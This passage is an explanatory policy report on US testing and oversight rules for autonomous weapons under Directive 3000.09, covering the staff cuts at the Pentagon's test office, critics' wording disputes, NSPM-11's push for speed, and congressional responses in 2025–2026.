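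The Secretary must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* (2026). The notice must give the reason, the weapon or technology and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The duty also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so reissuing the directive would not end it. In those 30 days, troops could receive and use a weapon before Congress learns of the waiver.

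### A review with almost no public record

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had yet needed senior review, so for the directive's first seven years or so, no case showed how much test evidence the approvers would require. Little information has become public since then. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

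Congress may know more than the public. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes an amendment that adds legal reviews to the annual report on these weapons. When the department notifies Congress of a change to the directive, it must also explain its reasons. Under these requirements, Congress learns of decisions after the department has made them and gets no vote on a weapon.

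### From 126 posts to 30

On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to reorganize, eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department has defended the cuts as saving money.

The test office's authorized civilian posts fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30, and its oversight list shrank by about a third, from 265 programs to 173, according to GAO figures cited in an August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The number of programs per civilian post therefore rose from roughly 2.1 before the order to 5.8 after it, though this calculation ignores military staff and contractors, and some posts were never tied to particular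 programs.

GAO found that the reductions limited both the depth and the breadth of oversight. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to follow classified programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff were assigned more programs, or programs in kinds of warfare they did not know well. The letter from Warren and Norcross quotes GAO's finding that the office also lost senior civilians who had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs, which matters when a junior official has to tell a general that a test was inadequate.

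GAO found that the staff who remained after the cuts had more to cover and less access to data, which makes it hard to believe that the cuts as a whole removed only redundant work or helped the staff focus. The savings argument has some merit if the lost work was redundant, and a shorter list could in principle let the staff concentrate on the most important programs.

Autonomous weapons bought through the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined pathway that skips some of the usual steps, are a particular concern. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active programs on that pathway (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs. Its staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational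 and live-fire testing. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for an autonomous weapon on this pathway, but DOT&E does not evaluate the weapon if it is not on the list.

Some in Congress have tried to reverse the trend. *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (Defense-Aerospace) reports that Norcross proposed language for the fiscal 2026 defense bill to expand the office's powers and resources. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by August the office had taken all its public reports off its website. The law still requires an annual report to Congress, but outside researchers have lost an important way to find out how weapons performed.

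The May 2025 order's instruction to eliminate DOT&E's non-statutory functions may matter as much for Directive 3000.09 as the order's staff cuts. Statute gives DOT&E the power to approve test plans for listed programs, but its duties to set standards for testing autonomy and for monitoring weapons after fielding come from the directive. The instruction could put those duties at risk, even though the directive is still in force.

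These duties also take a lot of work. If the services owned twenty autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons and updated each one's software monthly, there would be 240 updates a year. For each update, someone has to determine whether there is a new operating state, what tests it needs and whether the whole weapon should go back for operational testing. The 2023 text leaves these decisions to DOT&E, even for weapons that are not on the oversight list. If the office has nobody free to make them, the program must still do "appropriate" testing, but in practice the service that wants the update will decide what is appropriate.

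## How outside critics judged the testing rules

Some critics think the testing rules are too lax, while the White House wants fewer barriers to fielding new weapons quickly.

### How much confidence is sufficient

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 text, described the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" as "a softer requirement" in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In a February 2023 review, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also judged the new phrase weaker and counted six uses of it. They worried that, because the 2023 text states that testing, training and doctrine "will provide" this confidence, a program might treat completing those steps as proof that the weapon is robust enough.

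Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters on the day of the revision's release that it clarified the language, kept the same approval requirements and was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). These remarks don't answer Scharre's point, which is about what the tests must show, not who approves the weapon. The standard of evidence could become easier to meet even if the approvals stayed much as they were.

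How much easier this is depends on another 2023 addition, which defines minimizing failure as reducing risk to "acceptable levels". Some such definition was necessary because no weapon that fires is certain never to hit the wrong target. But the 2023 text doesn't specify the acceptable failure rate or how much confidence is required that the rate has been achieved.

The accepted failure rate can affect the amount of testing more than the required confidence level does. As calculated earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a munition fails less than once in 100 trials takes 299 trials without a failure. Lowering the confidence level to 80% would reduce that to 161 trials, while keeping it at 95% but accepting one failure in 20 would reduce it to 59. Making both changes would reduce it to 32. Scharre's objection to "sufficient confidence" is fair, but a lenient reading of "acceptable" could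 weaken the tests more, even under the old word "ensure".

The under secretary for research must oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. Without them, the military service and the officials reviewing its weapon have to decide this case by case.

### Three more disputes over wording

Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of "unintended engagement". In 2012 the term covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend as targets. The 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. The organization fears that programs will now try to prevent attacks on the wrong target but overlook damage to civilian infrastructure near the intended target. An unnamed Pentagon official replied at a briefing for civil society groups that the department had meant to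 broaden the definition.

If a drone hits the correct missile launcher and the blast also wrecks a water pumping station, a tester using the 2012 wording could record the damage to the station as an unintended engagement. The 2023 definition still includes *unacceptable* collateral damage, so the tester would have to decide whether the damage was unacceptable. The change leaves more to judgment, but damage to civilian infrastructure can still count in the tests.

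The department also deleted a phrase about unauthorized parties gaining control of a weapon. The official said this was for "technical accuracy", because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". The deletion seems to matter little for testing, because the 2023 rules on monitoring still cover "interference by unauthorized parties".

A third change, from "shall" to "will", seems even weaker evidence of a retreat. The official attributed it to the department's style guide, which has a rule against using "shall".

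### What a waiver leaves standing

Human Rights Watch considers the waiver for "urgent military need" one of the main loopholes. It criticizes the waiver's effect on senior review and does not claim that a waiver cancels the testing requirements. Scharre similarly describes the clause as an escape from the approval process. The directive's text supports this narrower reading because the waiver does not apply to Section 3, which covers testing.

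Human Rights Watch wanted the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. At the January 2023 briefing, the Pentagon official declined to say whether any weapon had gone through review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports a similar answer from a spokesperson, who said the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed but could not discuss particular ones.

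The secrecy makes even the department's 2019 statement that no weapon had needed senior review hard to interpret. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that it could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any such weapon had received a waiver. The newer requirement to notify Congress of waivers should let the defense committees tell which happened in future cases, but the department does not have to publish the test evidence.

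Human Rights Watch identified another gap, which exists even without a waiver. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so its testing rules do not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### Software that changes faster than its tests

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the more basic difficulty that testers cannot test complex autonomous software exhaustively. This is a stronger objection to the 2012 word "ensure" than to "sufficient confidence". The 2023 text also reduces the problem somewhat by requiring limits on the area of an engagement as well as its duration. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that lacks either limit. A drone confined to one valley for thirty minutes will encounter fewer situations than one roaming a country for a week, though the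 enemy in the valley can still create new ones.

Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that military AI models benefit from retraining on current data from the war zone, but that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They add that even small changes to the data or training process can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to interpret.

Wood and Hamilton think that if review begins only when a weapon is ready for deployment, testers will find faults too late and troops will receive outdated models. Suppose a company retrains its target-recognition model every month and testing takes three months. By the time testers find a fault in the first version, the company has built three more on top of it and may have to rework them all. The troops also receive a model that is already three months old.

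Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies to comment during development, if the company wants them to, so that review runs alongside development. The same advice would help with a weapon's legal review, the senior review and testing, because all three draw on much of the same evidence. Wood and Hamilton think the time pressure is greatest in the senior review.

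The directive already has some features of a continuous process. Officials review the test plans before formal development, and the service has to monitor the weapon after fielding. The advisers would help mainly between those points, for example by warning a company in the first month that its training images show no launchers under camouflage.

But advice does not replace trials, because an adviser who approves of the new images still cannot know how often the retrained model will mistake a farm truck for a launcher. Participation would also be voluntary, so the company with the most to hide could decline. Wood and Hamilton themselves say the proposal is no "silver bullet", and it is more convincing as a way to find faults early than to establish how well the finished weapon works.

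### The same drone under two descriptions

Noah Tan objects in Just Security that some weapons can now work fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Companies may add to the confusion by describing their products in whatever terms win contracts.

The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a weapon is autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described its possible use in Libya to find and attack retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Inspecting the drone might show whether it could select a target on its own, but not whether it had done so in Libya or whether its users had intended it to.

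The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no intended autonomous mode. Scharre reads the 2023 wording as requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, apart from the exempt defensive uses. A drone with a labeled switch for autonomous attack would therefore need review. The rule is less clear for a drone whose software could choose targets but whose service forbids this in the operating manual, because the service could argue that the drone has the ability but no intended autonomous mode.

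Labeling a weapon semi-autonomous affects the senior review more than the duty to test, since Section 3 also covers semi-autonomous weapons. But the label can influence what the testers try. If an operator is supposed to approve a drone's every target, a test team will probably spend its flights on whether the drone presents targets clearly and obeys a refusal. It may fly few trials, or none, in which the drone selects a target by itself. If a commander then permits autonomous attacks during a war, the earlier tests will provide little evidence of the risk. Under the 2023 text, the new use should bring the drone into senior review and lead to more tests, but this depends on the service recognizing that the weapon's category has changed.

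Scharre thinks the 2023 requirement to document exemptions makes it less likely that a weapon will wrongly skip review, because it in effect adds an item to programs' checklists. An inspector or a congressional committee can also question a written decision later.

Tan wants clearer definitions but no overhaul of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, goes further and proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. If the department adopted that idea and left Section 3 as it is, the testing rules could apply to software that recommends targets to a commander. Testers would then have to check how errors pass from one part of the chain to another, a much bigger job than testing a drone.

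### The case for speed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, backed the argument that rules delay useful weapons. The memorandum blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors kept deploying AI and autonomous technology. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must have it reviewed every year.

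Delay does put soldiers at risk, because a better drone still being tested cannot protect them from attack, and an enemy can use the extra months to change tactics. Wood and Hamilton note that Ukraine has adapted weapons and software within days, which the United States and its NATO allies generally cannot do.

The memorandum does not identify a weapon that Directive 3000.09 delayed, or separate time spent on tests from time spent waiting for signatures. The senior review is unlikely to have delayed many weapons before 2019 if none had been required to undergo it. It may still have affected design choices, since a service could choose a semi-autonomous design to avoid the review, and no record of delays would show this.

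The memorandum also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems, and the updated directive must be consistent with that policy. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI, and the memorandum calls for an AI test range if money is available. Deleting the testing rules would therefore conflict with the order to revise them. Moving work away from DOT&E or allowing shorter tests might not conflict with it, because the memorandum does not mention that office or set a minimum amount of testing.

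Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. CSIS highlights the annual review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The department previously had to update or cancel a directive within ten years. Annual reviews could bring new test methods into the rules sooner, but a weapon that takes four years to develop might face several versions of the rules. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

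Horowitz, who had left government by then, was not especially worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability and that his team had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. Soldiers have good reason to want weapons that work, but the officials running a program also want to deliver it on time, and this conflict led Congress to create DOT&E.

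### Gallego's questions and the Senate's bill

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, feared that a rushed update would leave less time for testing. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Such incidents could also lead allies to withdraw permission for the United States to use their bases and airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

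A test team usually asks whether jamming or decoys can make a weapon miss. To address Gallego's scenario, it must also ask whether an enemy can make the weapon hit a particular wrong target, such as an allied patrol. The 2023 text covers both questions through its rules on countermeasures and cybersecurity, but a shortened test plan might leave out the second.

In his letter, Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organization, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during testing. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop reported the letter's main points in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, and Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not yet received a reply.

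A defense official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the official did not say whether the department would shorten testing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put many of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 that the committee finished on 10 June. The draft would codify the senior review and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and the department to collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. But the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

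The draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, a heavier duty than evaluating whether weapons on its list have met the test standards. Because the duty would be statutory, it would fall outside the 2025 order to eliminate "non-statutory" functions. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. With 30 authorized civilian posts and a third of its budget, the office could not do much of this work itself.

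The incident records might improve testing more than the stronger wording would. If three drones in different units each lost track of a vehicle behind a building and attacked a different vehicle, testers with shared records could reproduce the error and check the next software release for it. Without those records, each unit might treat its case as an isolated malfunction.

The House Armed Services Committee's less specific version tells the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more decisions to the department. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, cites the authorization act by its bill number, S. 4784, not as an enacted law.

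### The update due in September

No revised Directive 3000.09 was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the President's deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still cited the 2023 text and treated a revision as a proposed remedy. The 2023 testing rules and DOT&E duties therefore cannot be compared with those of a public successor.

The department may have met the deadline by approving a text without releasing it. That would differ from 2023, when it published the new directive on the day it took effect. The defense committees should know whether the department approved a text, since the law entitles them to notice of a change.

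The department is reorganizing the forces that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and planned to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress by the end of 2026. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

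The 2023 testing rules cover all combatant commands, so they would apply to the new command. But they assign the job of arranging monitoring with DOT&E to the secretaries of the military departments and the head of Special Operations Command. If the new command bought its own drones, the Defense Department would have to decide who was responsible for noticing when a software update or a new battlefield required more tests.
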